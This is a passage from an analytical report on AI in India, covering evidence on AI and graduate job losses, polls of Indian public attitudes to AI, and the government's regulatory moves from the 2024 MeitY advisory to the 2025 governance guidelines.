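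On this evidence, the end of the boom and weak spending probably caused most of the slowdown up to 2024. AI is a likely reason routine jobs have continued to shrink since then while specialist jobs have grown. The published figures are too coarse to determine whether AI's share of the overall weakness is small or large.

### What data would settle it

The government's assessment relies heavily on evidence from other countries. Its Economic Survey for 2025–26 drew some near-term reassurance from early evidence from advanced economies, according to The Federal. Newer evidence is less reassuring. S&P Global found that AI had a mildly negative effect on employment worldwide over the previous year (Rao's *AI boom promises productivity gains but poses challenges for jobs* (2026)). Stanford researchers found slower hiring of young workers in American occupations exposed to AI, but no significant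 rise in unemployment there, as Pokharna notes. America buys much of India's software work, so the American labour market may react quite differently from India's.

An Indian study could compare young and experienced workers within the same company, in jobs that AI can do and in jobs that it can't. If Infosys loses a large client, hiring of both junior testers and junior office staff should fall. If AI is the cause, hiring should fall further for junior testers than for junior office staff, and the difference should appear after the company adopts the tools. The provident fund, to which formal employers contribute for their workers, has monthly payroll records that could support this comparison, but researchers would need to add each worker's occupation.

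Researchers would also need to know what Indian workers in each occupation do. ICPP's *India's Jobs in Transition*, a report from Ashoka University, calls for an Indian version of O*NET, the American database of the tasks and skills in each occupation. Without one, they often have to assume that a software tester in Pune does the same work as one in Texas.

The companies have the most direct evidence. For each contract, they know how many hours the work took before and after AI, what the client paid, and whether the client then ordered more. Publishing totals by type of work and level of experience would show whether cheaper software brings in enough new orders to keep people employed. Disclosing AI layoffs, as NITES wants, would help less because it would miss the vacancies that companies never fill.

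A recovery in client spending would also be a useful test. If revenue at these firms grew by 8 or 10 per cent a year and they still hired no more graduates than they do now, weak demand could no longer be the main explanation.

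## Whether the Indian public is worried

Indians seem less worried about AI than people in most other countries that pollsters have surveyed. But many Indians have never heard of it, and those who have are often both excited and nervous. Poll results vary widely, with the share of Indians who fear losing their job to AI ranging from 17 to 68 per cent. Most of the differences come from whom the pollsters asked and how they worded the question.

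### What a national sample thinks

The best evidence about the whole country comes from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a 25-country survey by the American pollster Pew Research Center. Pew interviewed a national sample of Indian adults face to face in early 2025. Interviewers described AI as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech, and asked how much people had heard or read about it. Of those surveyed, 14 per cent had heard a lot, 32 per cent a little and 35 per cent nothing, while 19 per cent gave no answer. India and Kenya were the only countries surveyed where fewer than half of adults had heard of AI. Even among Indians under 35, only 19 per cent had heard a lot.

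The interviewers then asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel. In India, 19 per cent were more concerned than excited, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 39 per cent felt both equally. The median share of people who were more concerned than excited was 34 per cent across the 25 countries, and only South Korea had a smaller share than India.

India's figure for concern is low partly because 26 per cent of Indians gave no answer, the highest share in the survey. Of those who did answer, 26 per cent were mainly concerned and 22 per cent mainly excited. That is still less concern than in most countries, but it does not show widespread enthusiasm.

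Unanswered questions also make it hard to follow Indian opinion over time. In notes to a later survey, Pew Research Center (2026) warned that some of its Indian results from 2023 were not directly comparable with newer ones because the share of people who gave no answer had changed so much. If the next survey shows more concern about AI, that may just be because more people were willing to answer.

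### Why urban and online surveys look different

The polling company Ipsos (2026) got much more positive results when it interviewed 1,000 Indians online, all from the top consumer class, which market researchers define by education and household possessions. The interviews took place in March and April 2026, according to Ipsos' *71% Indians Say AI’s Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026). AI made 79 per cent of them excited and 63 per cent nervous, and 80 per cent thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. The head of Ipsos India acknowledged that the respondents were more urban and of a higher social class than the country as a whole.

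Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness separately, so people could say yes to both. At least 42 per cent must have done so, since the two shares, 79 and 63 per cent, add up to 142. Pew made people choose, and someone with both feelings would probably have picked "equally". Among the Indians who answered Pew's question, 78 per cent felt at least as much concern as excitement, and 74 per cent felt at least as much excitement as concern. These figures are fairly close to the Ipsos ones, but the comparison is rough because people who feel very little of either can also answer "equally".

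The choice of sample also matters, and Ipsos has unintentionally shown how much. Its 2025 survey covered about 2,200 Indians from a wider range of urban classes, and interviewers met about 1,800 of them in person, according to Agency Reporter's *Trust and transparency emerge key cornerstones of AI usage among Indians* (2025). The 2025 results in the table come from Ipsos' *Trust and transparency emerge key cornerstones of AI usage among Indians* (2025).

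| Percentage of Indians who say | 2025, wider urban sample | 2026, top class, online |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes them excited | 65 | 79 |
| AI makes them nervous | 66 | 63 |
| AI will help the economy | 49 | 65 |
| AI will help their health | 50 | 64 |
| AI will reduce the time it takes to get things done | 51 | 73 |
| They trust AI not to discriminate | 67 | 80 |
| Companies should disclose their use of AI | 67 | 83 |

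The headline figure for excitement rose by 14 points in a year. AI improved a great deal in that time, so some of the change may be real. But urban Indians' answers became much more positive about nearly everything just as Ipsos stopped interviewing the less well-off among them, so the change in sample probably explains much of the rise.

Indians had earlier been growing more anxious about AI. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) found that nervousness rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise of any country surveyed, while excitement rose by only 2. The rise looks smaller over a longer period, since almost six in ten urban Indians were already nervous in an Ipsos survey covered by MediaNews4U (2023).

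In a third large survey, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), 78 per cent of Indians were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, but only 22 per cent thought its risks outweighed its benefits. These findings are compatible, because a person can worry about deepfakes and still find AI worth having.

The people in that survey were much more familiar with AI than most Indians. About 54 per cent had personally experienced or seen negative outcomes from it, whereas only 46 per cent of the national sample had heard of it. The university's researchers ran the survey independently, but KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, helped pay for it.

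### Fear of losing a job

The job surveys vary even more. The lowest figure comes from *People at Work 2025* (Hayes, Northup and Richardson, 2025), a survey of about 38,000 workers in 34 markets by the research arm of the payroll company ADP. The highest is in S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026), published a year after its interviews.

| Survey | Interviews | Indians surveyed | Statement | Result |
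|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, in MediaNews4U | 2023 | Urban adults | AI is likely to replace my current job | 51% |
| Hayes and colleagues | July–August 2024 | Workers | "I am scared that my job will be replaced by AI" | 17% strongly agree |
| S&P Global | June 2025 | 1,000 adults who use the internet | I am afraid that AI "could someday eliminate my job" | 68% agree, including 32% strongly |
| Ipsos | March–April 2026 | 1,000 adults of the top class, online | AI could replace my role | 58% |

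The 17 per cent includes only people who strongly agreed. Worldwide, 10 per cent of workers in the ADP survey strongly agreed that they were scared and another 21 per cent agreed. If Indian answers were split in the same proportions, about half of Indian workers were scared to some degree. The fair comparison is therefore between the 17 per cent and S&P's 32 per cent, and the gap between those figures is much smaller.

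The wording may explain much of the remaining difference. People can more easily agree that AI "could someday" eliminate a job than that it will, because "someday" could be any time in the rest of a career. S&P also did its interviews a year later and only included people who were online.

Ipsos asked people what they expected, which can differ from what they feared. A tester who plans to retire in three years may expect AI to take over the work and not mind, while a young accountant may worry about it even if it seems unlikely. The rise from 51 to 58 per cent between the two Ipsos surveys is weak evidence of a trend, because the wording changed ("likely to" is a stronger claim than "could") and the later sample was richer.

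ADP's publicity made the confusion worse. Its *India Among Most Optimistic on AI’s impact at Work* (2025) said that "only 17%" of Indian employees believed AI would replace their jobs. This left out the word "strongly" and presented a fear as a prediction. "Only" was also an odd choice, because India had the second-highest share of frightened workers of the 34 markets, after Egypt. The Free Press Journal's *Indians Second In World To Feel 'AI Will Positively Impact Jobs'*, an agency story, then repeated the mistake.

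All four results in the table are about the respondent's own job. People are often gloomier about jobs in general. In the United States, 64 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, according to Stanford HAI, but only 45 per cent of the Americans in the S&P survey feared for their own. The same may be true in India, where someone with a secure government job could be calm about it and still worry about the job prospects of a daughter studying engineering.

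In the S&P survey, over 70 per cent of Indians aged 18 to 44 feared that AI could eliminate their job, compared with just over half of older Indians. The age gap fits the weak job market for graduates, although fear is a poor measure of how many jobs AI has taken. S&P found no sign that education or income much affected this fear in the four countries it surveyed, so the worry extends well beyond software engineers.

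In July and August 2025, 30 per cent of Indian workers were confident that their job was safe from elimination, the third-highest share of 36 markets, according to ADP's *India Leads APAC in Job Security Confidence* (2026). The question did not mention AI, and many workers can be frightened even in a country that ranks high on confidence.

But a simpler reason why Indians rank near the top for both hope and fear may be that some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. In the survey by Hayes and colleagues, India ranked second for workers who strongly agreed that AI would improve their job, second for those who were scared of losing it, and third for those who had no idea how AI would change it. If acquiescence is more common in India than in Sweden or Japan, which had the smallest shares of scared workers, it partly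 explains India's high rankings. The Pew question is less vulnerable to this problem because it offered a choice between feelings instead of a statement to agree with.

### Trust in India to regulate AI

Indians stand out most for their trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the Pew survey, 89 per cent had some or a lot of trust in India to do so, the highest share of the 25 countries, including 71 per cent who had a lot. The median for people's trust in their own country was 55 per cent. Fewer Indians trusted the United States (64 per cent), the European Union (44 per cent) or China (27 per cent) to regulate AI.

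Many of the people who said they trusted India to regulate AI were probably not judging its AI policy. More than half of Indian adults had heard nothing about AI or gave no answer when asked, so at least 43 per cent of all adults must have been in that group and also trusted India to regulate it. While 26 per cent could not say how AI made them feel, only 6 per cent had no answer about India's ability to control it. The question also named the country rather than its government, so many people probably took it as a question about whether they believed in India.

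In a 2025 Ipsos survey, 65 per cent of urban Indians said they trusted the government to regulate AI responsibly. This is well below 89 per cent, but above the global average of 54 per cent that Stanford HAI reports. Either the word "government" or the more informed sample could explain the lower figure.

People can trust AI and still want rules for it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the global report on the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, found that 48 per cent of Indians thought AI regulation was necessary, compared with 70 per cent across all 47 countries. Some 73 per cent of Indians thought current safeguards were sufficient, although only 41 per cent knew of any AI regulations or policies in their country. Yet 87 per cent wanted laws and other action against misinformation made with AI. Support is evidently much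 higher when the question names a harm, so both opponents and supporters of an AI law could accurately cite the survey.

### Explanations for Indian optimism

Ipsos attributes the optimism to a young population and to digital payments, mobile banking and shopping apps, which have made AI feel like a natural next step. This is plausible, because someone who has watched UPI replace cash in a few years has good reason to expect the next technology to work as well. In many of the countries in the Pew survey, people who were online almost constantly were less likely to be mainly concerned about AI.

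But Ipsos did not compare people who rely on digital payments with similar people who don't, and nearly everyone in its sample probably uses them. Another survey of connected Indians, by the research firm Forrester, found much more alarm. Of about 1,500 people in India's big cities, 45 per cent believed that AI posed a serious threat to society, compared with 36 per cent in Australia and 28 per cent in Singapore, according to Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety*. About 95 per cent of these Indians knew about AI, which suggests that familiarity with technology is not enough to make people relaxed.

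Optimism is also common in other developing countries. Egypt and Nigeria were on either side of India in ADP's ranking of countries by how many workers expected AI to improve their jobs, and Gillespie and colleagues found that 57 per cent of people in emerging economies trusted AI, against 39 per cent in advanced ones. A good explanation should therefore apply beyond India. AI may look more attractive where people would often have no tutor or doctor without it, which is also the main argument of those who want to use AI for inclusion.

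Low awareness is another possible explanation, but it could be holding down excitement as well as concern. People who have never heard of AI can't worry about it, and many of them presumably didn't answer the Pew question, which kept India's share of concerned people down. But in many countries people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited, so greater awareness might make Indians more excited too. Low awareness alone doesn't keep concern low. In Kenya 49 per cent of people had heard nothing about AI, a larger share than in India, and 31 per cent were mainly concerned.

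In the Forrester survey, people who knew more about AI were more worried that it was biased. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Forrester's analyst, Vasupradha Srinivasan, that Indians' concerns came from a partial understanding of how AI works. The finding fits the cases of the ration cards and voter rolls, where those who looked closely at the software had more reason to object to it.

Trust in the authorities might also reassure people. In 19 of the countries that Poushter and colleagues surveyed, people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their own country to regulate it significantly more than people who were mainly concerned did. India was not one of the 19. With trust at 89 per cent in India, the two groups had little room to differ, so the explanation could still be right, but the Indian figures don't support it.

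The choice of sample is the main reason the Ipsos results differ from the national ones, though it does not explain the low level of concern that Pew found in its own national sample. Well-off Indians who use AI are enthusiastic and somewhat nervous. Across the country, mixed feelings and no opinion are far more common than either hope or fear, so public opinion could change quickly if AI began to affect people's lives more directly.

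### No figures on extinction

None of these surveys gives an Indian result on extinction, superintelligence or whether companies should slow down AI development. The closest is Forrester's finding that 45 per cent of people in big cities consider AI a serious threat to society. In the same survey, 73 per cent were worried about online scams that use AI, and many mentioned identity theft, fake news and deepfakes. People could easily have had those in mind when they agreed that AI was a serious threat, so the finding probably has little to do with human survival.

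These polls therefore don't show that ordinary Indians agree with the Indian executives and columnists who dismiss extinction as a rich country's worry. They also don't give Indians who share the worry grounds to claim public support for a pause.

A national poll on the subject would be hard to design. For the third of adults who have heard nothing about AI, the interviewer would have to explain what a superintelligent machine is before asking whether it is dangerous, and the answers would depend heavily on the explanation. A pollster could give different explanations to randomly chosen groups and report how much their answers differed. It would also help to ask people to rank loss of control against scams, job losses and wrongful exclusion from welfare, because someone who agrees that extinction is a risk may still want the government to deal with the other problems first.

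## The government's reluctance to legislate, and the 2024 advisory it revised

### Two statements in 2023

On 5 April 2023, two days after Rajiv Kumar, Sridhar Vembu and Sharad Sharma released their letter about AI, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave Parliament a written answer to a question from the MP Shyam Singh Yadav (Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*). He said the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence". He accepted that AI raised ethical concerns and risks, but said government agencies were already working on standards and promoting good practice (Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth*).

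Two months later his junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said India would regulate AI after all, to prevent harm to users. The rules would form part of the Digital India Act, a planned replacement for the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act). Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023), an agency article, called this a U-turn, and GZERO Media wrote that the government had "flip-flopped".

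The change was probably smaller than it looked. Mohanty and Sahu point out that MeitY's blueprint for the Digital India Act, from around the time of the April statement, already mentioned "regulation of high-risk AI systems". A government can refuse to slow an industry's growth and still want to punish the harm it does. But companies could not tell from either statement which products would count as harmful or high-risk, and the new Act was still a proposal in late 2024. By then MeitY was considering amending the old IT Act, because that would take less time.

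### The rules that already applied to platforms

The IT Act does not mention chatbots. It regulates "intermediaries", services such as social networks, search engines and online marketplaces that store or transmit information for other people. An intermediary is generally not liable for what its users post, as long as it takes certain precautions. Lawyers call this protection safe harbour.

Rules from 2021 describe the precautions. Rule 3(1)(b) lists eleven types of prohibited content, including obscenity, impersonation, deliberate misinformation and threats to national security. A platform must tell its users not to post such material and make reasonable efforts to keep it off the service. In a written answer to the upper house in February 2024, the government reminded MPs that platforms that fail to meet their obligations lose safe harbour and may face prosecution (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

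MeitY maintained that these rules were adequate for dealing with deepfakes, according to Chambers and Partners' *Investing in AI in India (Part 3)*. On 26 December 2023 the ministry reminded platforms to follow the rules in an advisory, a notice of how it interprets their existing duties. When a chatbot offended the government two months later, the ministry was already in the habit of responding to AI problems with advisories.

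### Gemini's answer about Modi

In February 2024 a journalist posted a screenshot of Gemini, Google's chatbot, answering whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini said he was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". Its reasons included his party's Hindu nationalism and treatment of dissent. The chatbot reportedly gave no clear answer to similar questions about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, an article from the Reuters Institute, the journalism research centre at Oxford.

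Chandrasekhar replied on X on 23 February that these were "direct violations" of Rule 3(1)(b) and of several provisions of criminal law. He tagged Google and his own ministry (Deccan Herald's *Journalist alleges bias in Google AI tool's response on Modi* (2024)). Google said it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics. Chandrasekhar answered that platforms were not exempt from the law.

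It is unclear which law Gemini had broken. Most of Rule 3(1)(b) is about what users post, but Google's own software had written this answer. The minister could point out that the rule also requires an intermediary to make reasonable efforts "by itself". But he would still have had to show that the answer belonged to one of the eleven types of prohibited content, and a statement that some experts hold a view is not false if some of them do. It was fair to complain that Gemini treated Modi and Trump inconsistently, but the rule does not require chatbots to answer questions about every politician in the same way.

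### The advisory of 1 March

A week later, on 1 March, MeitY issued *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). Its most important clause allowed platforms to offer "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to users in India only with the government's "explicit permission" and a label warning that the output might be wrong. The ministry asked platforms to comply immediately and to report back within 15 days.

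The advisory was almost certainly connected to Gemini, although it does not mention Gemini and MeitY presented it as a follow-up to the December notice. Explaining the advisory, Vaishnaw complained that some people had said "sorry we didn't test the model enough", and added, "That is not right" (Inc42's *Amid Outcry From Startups, Centre Exempts Healthcare, Agri Platforms*). A general election was also seven weeks away, with 986.8 million registered voters, according to The Stack's *India rushes to regulate AI*. The advisory told platforms not to let AI "threaten the integrity of the electoral process".

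The advisory may not have been mainly MeitY's idea. One official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that it resulted from another agency's influence. The official did not name the agency, and people in MeitY had reason to disown an unpopular document, so this is only weak evidence. But outside influence fits the ministry's usual preference for light regulation better than a sudden change of mind would.

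### Founders protest and the minister narrows the rule

Technology founders and investors objected to the advisory within days. Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born head of the American AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Martin Casado of the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz called it a travesty and wrote, "It's anti innovation. It's anti public" (CoinGeek's *India exempts startups in new regulation on releasing AI tools to public*). Pratik Desai, whose company Kissan AI makes an assistant for farmers, found it demotivating, according to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*. His objection must have been awkward for a government promoting AI advice for farmers as a public good.

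On 4 March Chandrasekhar clarified on X that the advisory was for "significant platforms" and that start-ups would not need permission. He also described permission, labels and consent as an "insurance policy" for platforms, because consumers could otherwise sue them (The Wire). Vaishnaw said the same day that the document was advice to test a model before launching it, not a "regulatory framework".

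The clarification left start-ups with a written instruction to seek permission and a social media post saying they could ignore it. Nothing in the advisory exempted start-ups, as the law firm ELP (2024) noted, and Chandrasekhar did not define a significant platform (Deccan Herald's *AI advisory not aimed at startups, says minister without clarifying term*). The 2021 rules define a "significant social media intermediary" as one with at least five million registered users in India, but that definition would not obviously cover a large AI company that runs no social network. Writing in *Analysis*, the lawyer Arya Tripathy (2024) adds that a minister's posts have no statutory effect.

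On 15 March, the day before platforms' reports were due, MeitY replaced the advisory.

### The two texts compared

The table draws on the 1 March text and on two accounts of its replacement, Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* and JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024).

| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
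| Under-tested or unreliable models | Government permission and a warning label | Warning label only |
| Telling users that output may be wrong | A consent pop-up "may be used" | A pop-up or an equivalent |
| Prohibited content | AI must not let users share content banned by Rule 3(1)(b) or break the IT Act | Kept, with a wider reference to other laws |
| Bias, discrimination and elections | Platforms must not permit bias or discrimination, or threats to the electoral process | Kept |
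| Warning users about penalties | Required, including in the terms of service | Kept |
| Possible deepfakes and misinformation | A permanent label or identifier that can help trace the content | Kept, and extended to people who alter the content |
| Report to the ministry | Within 15 days | Dropped |
| Penalties | A warning of possible prosecution | Kept |

MeitY dropped its most controversial demand but kept most of the rest. Some of the differences are smaller than they seem. For example, JSA lists the wider reference to other laws as a change, but Rule 3(1)(b) already prohibited content that "violates any law for the time being in force".

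The ministry sent the new text to eight services or companies, including Facebook, WhatsApp, Google and Microsoft. Inc42 reported that Sarvam and Krutrim, the main Indian start-ups building language models, did not receive it. The choice of recipients suggests that the government was mainly concerned with large companies. But JSA reads the duties as applying to all intermediaries and platforms, so a small company could not safely assume it was exempt because it had not received the text.

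Two of the surviving clauses are difficult to comply with. A platform can't guarantee that its AI is free of bias, because bias can enter at any stage from the training data to the way people use the product. Tripathy gives the example of Indian languages with gendered nouns, where a model may specify a man or a woman when the user wanted neither. Developers would need different tests for these languages than for English.

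The labelling clause calls for an identifier that could lead back to the person who first made a piece of misinformation. Tagging a picture is fairly easy, but tracing it to a person is hard, and services such as WhatsApp have struggled to identify where messages originated. A tag that did identify people would also help the authorities find those who joke about ministers. MeitY did not say which labels it would accept.

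### Whether the advisories were binding

Ministers said the first advisory was voluntary, according to the law firm JSA's *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), which adds that Indian courts have often held that advisories are not binding. *India's foray into regulating AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also says advisories are not binding rules but describes them as a useful guide to official thinking.

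Although it was called an advisory, the document looked binding because it said platforms "must" have permission, demanded immediate compliance and mentioned prosecution. ELP described its contents as a set of mandates.

Tripathy thinks the first advisory's permission requirement was arguably an overreach, since nothing in the IT Act lets MeitY license AI models and the advisory cited no specific power. But most of the second advisory explains how existing rules apply to AI, so a platform that ignored it might break no new rule and still fail to take the precautions the old ones require.

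Suppose a user makes a fake video of a candidate withdrawing from an election, using a platform's AI tool. If the platform has warned users, labelled the video and removed it promptly, it can argue that it took reasonable precautions and keep its safe harbour. If it has done none of this, a prosecutor could cite the advisory as evidence that the platform knew what the ministry expected. This would strengthen the case against the platform, even though the advisory is not itself the law the platform had broken.

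On this view, the clause on prohibited content is close to binding because it repeats Rule 3. The clause on bias has much weaker support, since the rule prohibits certain kinds of hateful or harassing content but not unequal treatment by an algorithm. The distinction may not matter much in practice for a large platform, which needs the government's goodwill and will probably do much of what a ministry asks, whether or not a court would enforce the request.

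Safe harbour also fits chatbots poorly, because the law was designed for companies that carry other people's words. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the Act's definitions were "being stretched too thin". Mohanty and Sahu want the government to rewrite the definitions so that developers and the companies that use their models each know their duties.

### What each side concluded

Opponents of regulation took the episode as proof that the government can't control AI by requiring permission, and they had good practical evidence. Tripathy points out that India had no standard for deciding whether a model was adequately tested, no certified laboratories to do the testing and no application procedure. Every language model makes mistakes, so every one is "unreliable" in the ordinary sense. The advisory also left open whether a company needed fresh permission each time it updated a model. If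 so, 50 companies each updating four AI products monthly would submit 2,400 applications a year, or nearly ten every working day.

This is a strong argument against MeitY's rule, but a weaker one against every kind of check before release. Medicines also need permission, and that system works because regulators have defined the tests. Tripathy contrasts the advisory with the American executive order of October 2023, which required certain developers to give the government their safety test results without making them wait for a licence. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025, but it shows that governments have options between licensing everything and requiring nothing.

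Free-speech critics concluded that ministers were improvising rules to protect politicians. The Stack reported suspicions of a "knee-jerk reaction" to the answer about Modi, and the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) described intensifying scrutiny of foreign technology companies before an election. The Reuters Institute article argued that damaging laws could be a bigger risk to India than the technology. It also reported that political parties were using AI in their own campaigns, including to make lifelike videos of dead leaders, and that X had withheld posts and accounts on government orders during the farmers' protests.

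The timing and Chandrasekhar's response to Gemini support these critics. But their explanation is incomplete, because the advisory also dealt with deepfakes, which had worried officials for months and could hurt opposition politicians as easily as ministers. The government may have got some of what it wanted without permission rules. Within weeks Google restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer, in India and elsewhere, "out of an abundance of caution".

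In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024), a researcher at the Singapore institute ISAS, offered a third, kinder reading, calling the advisory startling but taking its withdrawal as a sign of agility. The government did correct a bad rule in two weeks, which is unusually quick, but it could have avoided the rule altogether by publishing a draft for comment. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the advisory a "rushed foray into AI regulation", which seems fairer.

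### The case for restraint

Many critics of the advisory thought India should wait before passing any general AI law, rather than issue a better advisory. By late 2024 most of the people Mohanty and Sahu consulted favoured waiting. No industry representative they spoke to wanted a standalone AI law. Most of the activists, scholars and lawyers also opposed a comprehensive one for the time being, and one academic said India needed "more guidelines, less hard-coded legislation".

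The government is reluctant to legislate mainly because existing law covers much of what people fear from AI. A fraudster who clones someone's voice to steal money commits fraud, whatever software he uses. A company that exaggerates what its AI can do already breaks the law against misleading consumers. A separate offence for AI would add little and create disputes about which law applies. Mohanty and Sahu therefore want the government to identify the specific market failure that any new rule would address, such as harm to people outside the transaction or information that buyers can't get.

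But an existing law helps only if someone can use it. The families who lost their ration cards in Telangana could go to court, and the courts ordered checks, but many were still waiting months later. The data protection law exempts much of what the police do. Academics told Mohanty and Sahu that current law was poorly equipped for some new risks, and wanted regulators to step in where AI could do irreversible harm or violate fundamental rights. The argument for relying on existing law is therefore good for ordinary crimes and commercial disputes but much weaker for the state's own use of AI.

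A second argument is that early rules favour large firms, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for every company. If testing and paperwork cost 50 lakh rupees, they would take up 10 per cent of annual revenue for a start-up earning 5 crore rupees, but 0.01 per cent for a company earning 5,000 crore. One founder told Mohanty and Sahu that India's advantage lies in applications, so rules for companies that use AI models would fall on the part of the industry where India is strongest.

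Some large firms want rules. Microsoft has called for new laws on "highly capable AI foundation models", and Google has called for rules in India that depend on how risky a use is. Their motive could be civic spirit or a wish to burden smaller rivals. Whether rules would do so depends on how they are written. A threshold based on revenue, users or computing power would spare small companies, as Chandrasekhar tried to do in a post on X. One scholar called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits established companies, since they too gain from having no rules.

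The third argument is that AI changes too fast for legislation. Udayavani warned in August 2023 that a comprehensive law might quickly become outdated. One industry executive told Mohanty and Sahu that "urgency will create problematic regulation". Europe offers some support for this. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, Adarsh R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that legislators later had to revise the schedule for several of the Act's duties on high-risk systems. A parliament can reduce the problem by setting duties in law and leaving the technical details to a regulator that can update them. India did something like this with the IT Act, whose rules ministers have amended repeatedly. Critics complain that this made it too easy for ministers to extend their powers.

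Waiting also makes it harder to demand a different design later, once public bodies and companies have built their services around a model. Supporters of restraint tend to leave this out. Restraint is most persuasive as a plan to gather evidence and then decide, and someone in government has to gather that evidence.

### The AI Safety Institute

An AI safety institute is one way to do that. Britain announced the first after the Bletchley summit in 2023, and at Seoul in May 2024 the EU and ten countries, including Britain, agreed to work together on such institutes. *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024), an essay by the then director of Carnegie India, describes Indians as divided about whether their country should set one up.

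Supporters thought an institute would give the government technical skills it lacked and give India and other developing countries a say in global standards. Sceptics in industry and government expected another layer of bureaucracy and asked whether India was considering one only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri proposed basing the institute at a leading technical university or a similar hub, with links to projects in fields such as farming, water and health. He wanted it to stay out of domestic regulation, which ministries could handle.

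On 30 January 2025, as the government invited proposals for Indian foundation models, Vaishnaw announced an AI Safety Institute with a hub-and-spoke structure, in which a central office coordinates research by universities and other partner institutions. The institute belongs to the "Safe & Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission. It is not a regulator and has no statutory power to inspect a company's model or stop its release.

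A network spares the government from competing with AI companies to recruit a large staff, and a researcher in Jodhpur or Chennai may know more about Indian languages and conditions than staff at a central laboratory would. Research funded under the same part of the mission includes tools to detect deepfakes, methods for making a trained model forget particular data, and work on gender bias in language models for farming. These subjects are closer to those of the December 2023 and March 2024 advisories than to the worries about loss of control raised at the Bletchley summit.

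The weakness of the institute's design is that it relies on academics, who have students, grants and priorities of their own. A network of part-time partners may be too slow if a ministry needs to know within a week whether a new model is safe to use in a welfare office. Access is also voluntary, so a company can decline to share a model when it has most to hide. The institute could have helped with one defect of the March 2024 advisory by defining "under-tested", but it could not have supplied the legal power the advisory lacked.

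### The AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025

MeitY prepared its next general statement on AI much more carefully than the advisory. A subcommittee published a draft report for comment in January 2025, and a second committee, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, then wrote the AI Governance Guidelines that the ministry released in November. The guidelines rest on seven principles, which the committee called sutras, after the short instructive sayings in ancient Indian texts.

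| Sutra | What it asks for, in brief |
|---|---|
| Trust is the foundation | Developers, users and institutions need reasons to trust AI, or they will not adopt it |
| People first | AI should serve people, and people should keep oversight of it |
| Innovation over restraint | Other things being equal, prefer responsible innovation to caution |
| Fairness and equity | AI should include people and not discriminate |
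| Accountability | It should be clear who is responsible for what |
| Understandable by design | Users and regulators should get explanations they can follow |
| Safety, resilience and sustainability | Systems should be robust, limit harm and use resources responsibly |

Few people would object to six of these sutras. The third takes a side, but it is qualified by the phrase "other things being equal", and a regulator who thinks a product could do serious harm can fairly reply that other things are not equal. The sutra is most likely to matter in doubtful cases, where officials following it would let a product go ahead.

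The committee did not recommend a separate AI law. It thought existing laws could deal with many of the risks. For example, the IT Act and the criminal code could be used against deepfakes, and the data protection law could cover personal information used in training. It wanted the government to look for gaps and fill them with specific amendments, including to the IT Act definitions that had caused confusion in 2024. Meanwhile, companies would make voluntary commitments, and a national database would collect reports of AI incidents. New laws could follow if evidence showed they were needed.

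Sector regulators would keep their powers, with support from the AI Governance Group, its expert committee and the AI Safety Institute. If a bank's lending software turned down too many women, for example, the central bank would decide whether this broke its rules, and the institute might help measure the bias. The Governance Group would get involved if the case also concerned another regulator.

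This is more coherent than the advisories, and the incident database could supply the evidence that both sides of the argument lack. But a company or state department that ignores a sutra faces no penalty. Prabhakar and colleagues explain that a study of AI policy should record legal force separately from content because voluntary guidance can describe good practice in more detail than a statute and still give an injured person nothing to enforce. The principle of accountability would not have restored Bismillah Bee's ration card, because she needed a duty on officials to consider her evidence, a deadline, and someone with the power to overrule them.

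The database has a similar difficulty, because companies have little reason to report their own failures voluntarily, and people who lose a benefit to a faulty match may never learn that software was involved. A small number of reports could therefore mean either that AI is safe or that failures are going unreported, and officials who want to avoid a law would be tempted to assume that AI is safe.

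On 19 December 2025, about six weeks after MeitY released the guidelines, the government said India did not need a cross-sector AI law at that stage. This position was narrower than Vaishnaw's in April 2023, when he ruled out regulating AI's growth at all. It left room for rules from sector regulators, amendments to existing laws, and a cross-sector law later. The government brought in binding rules on deepfakes in 2026, and in October that year it announced that AI's risks called for a law.

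## Whether the 2026 summit moved attention away from safety

The declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 doesn't contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm", although Britain started the series of summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 because it was worried about dangerous AI. The diplomatic text changed a great deal over those years, but much of the change came in Paris, a year before New Delhi. People at the New Delhi summit still talked about AI's dangers, some from the main stage, and by October India's government was saying that those dangers called for a law.

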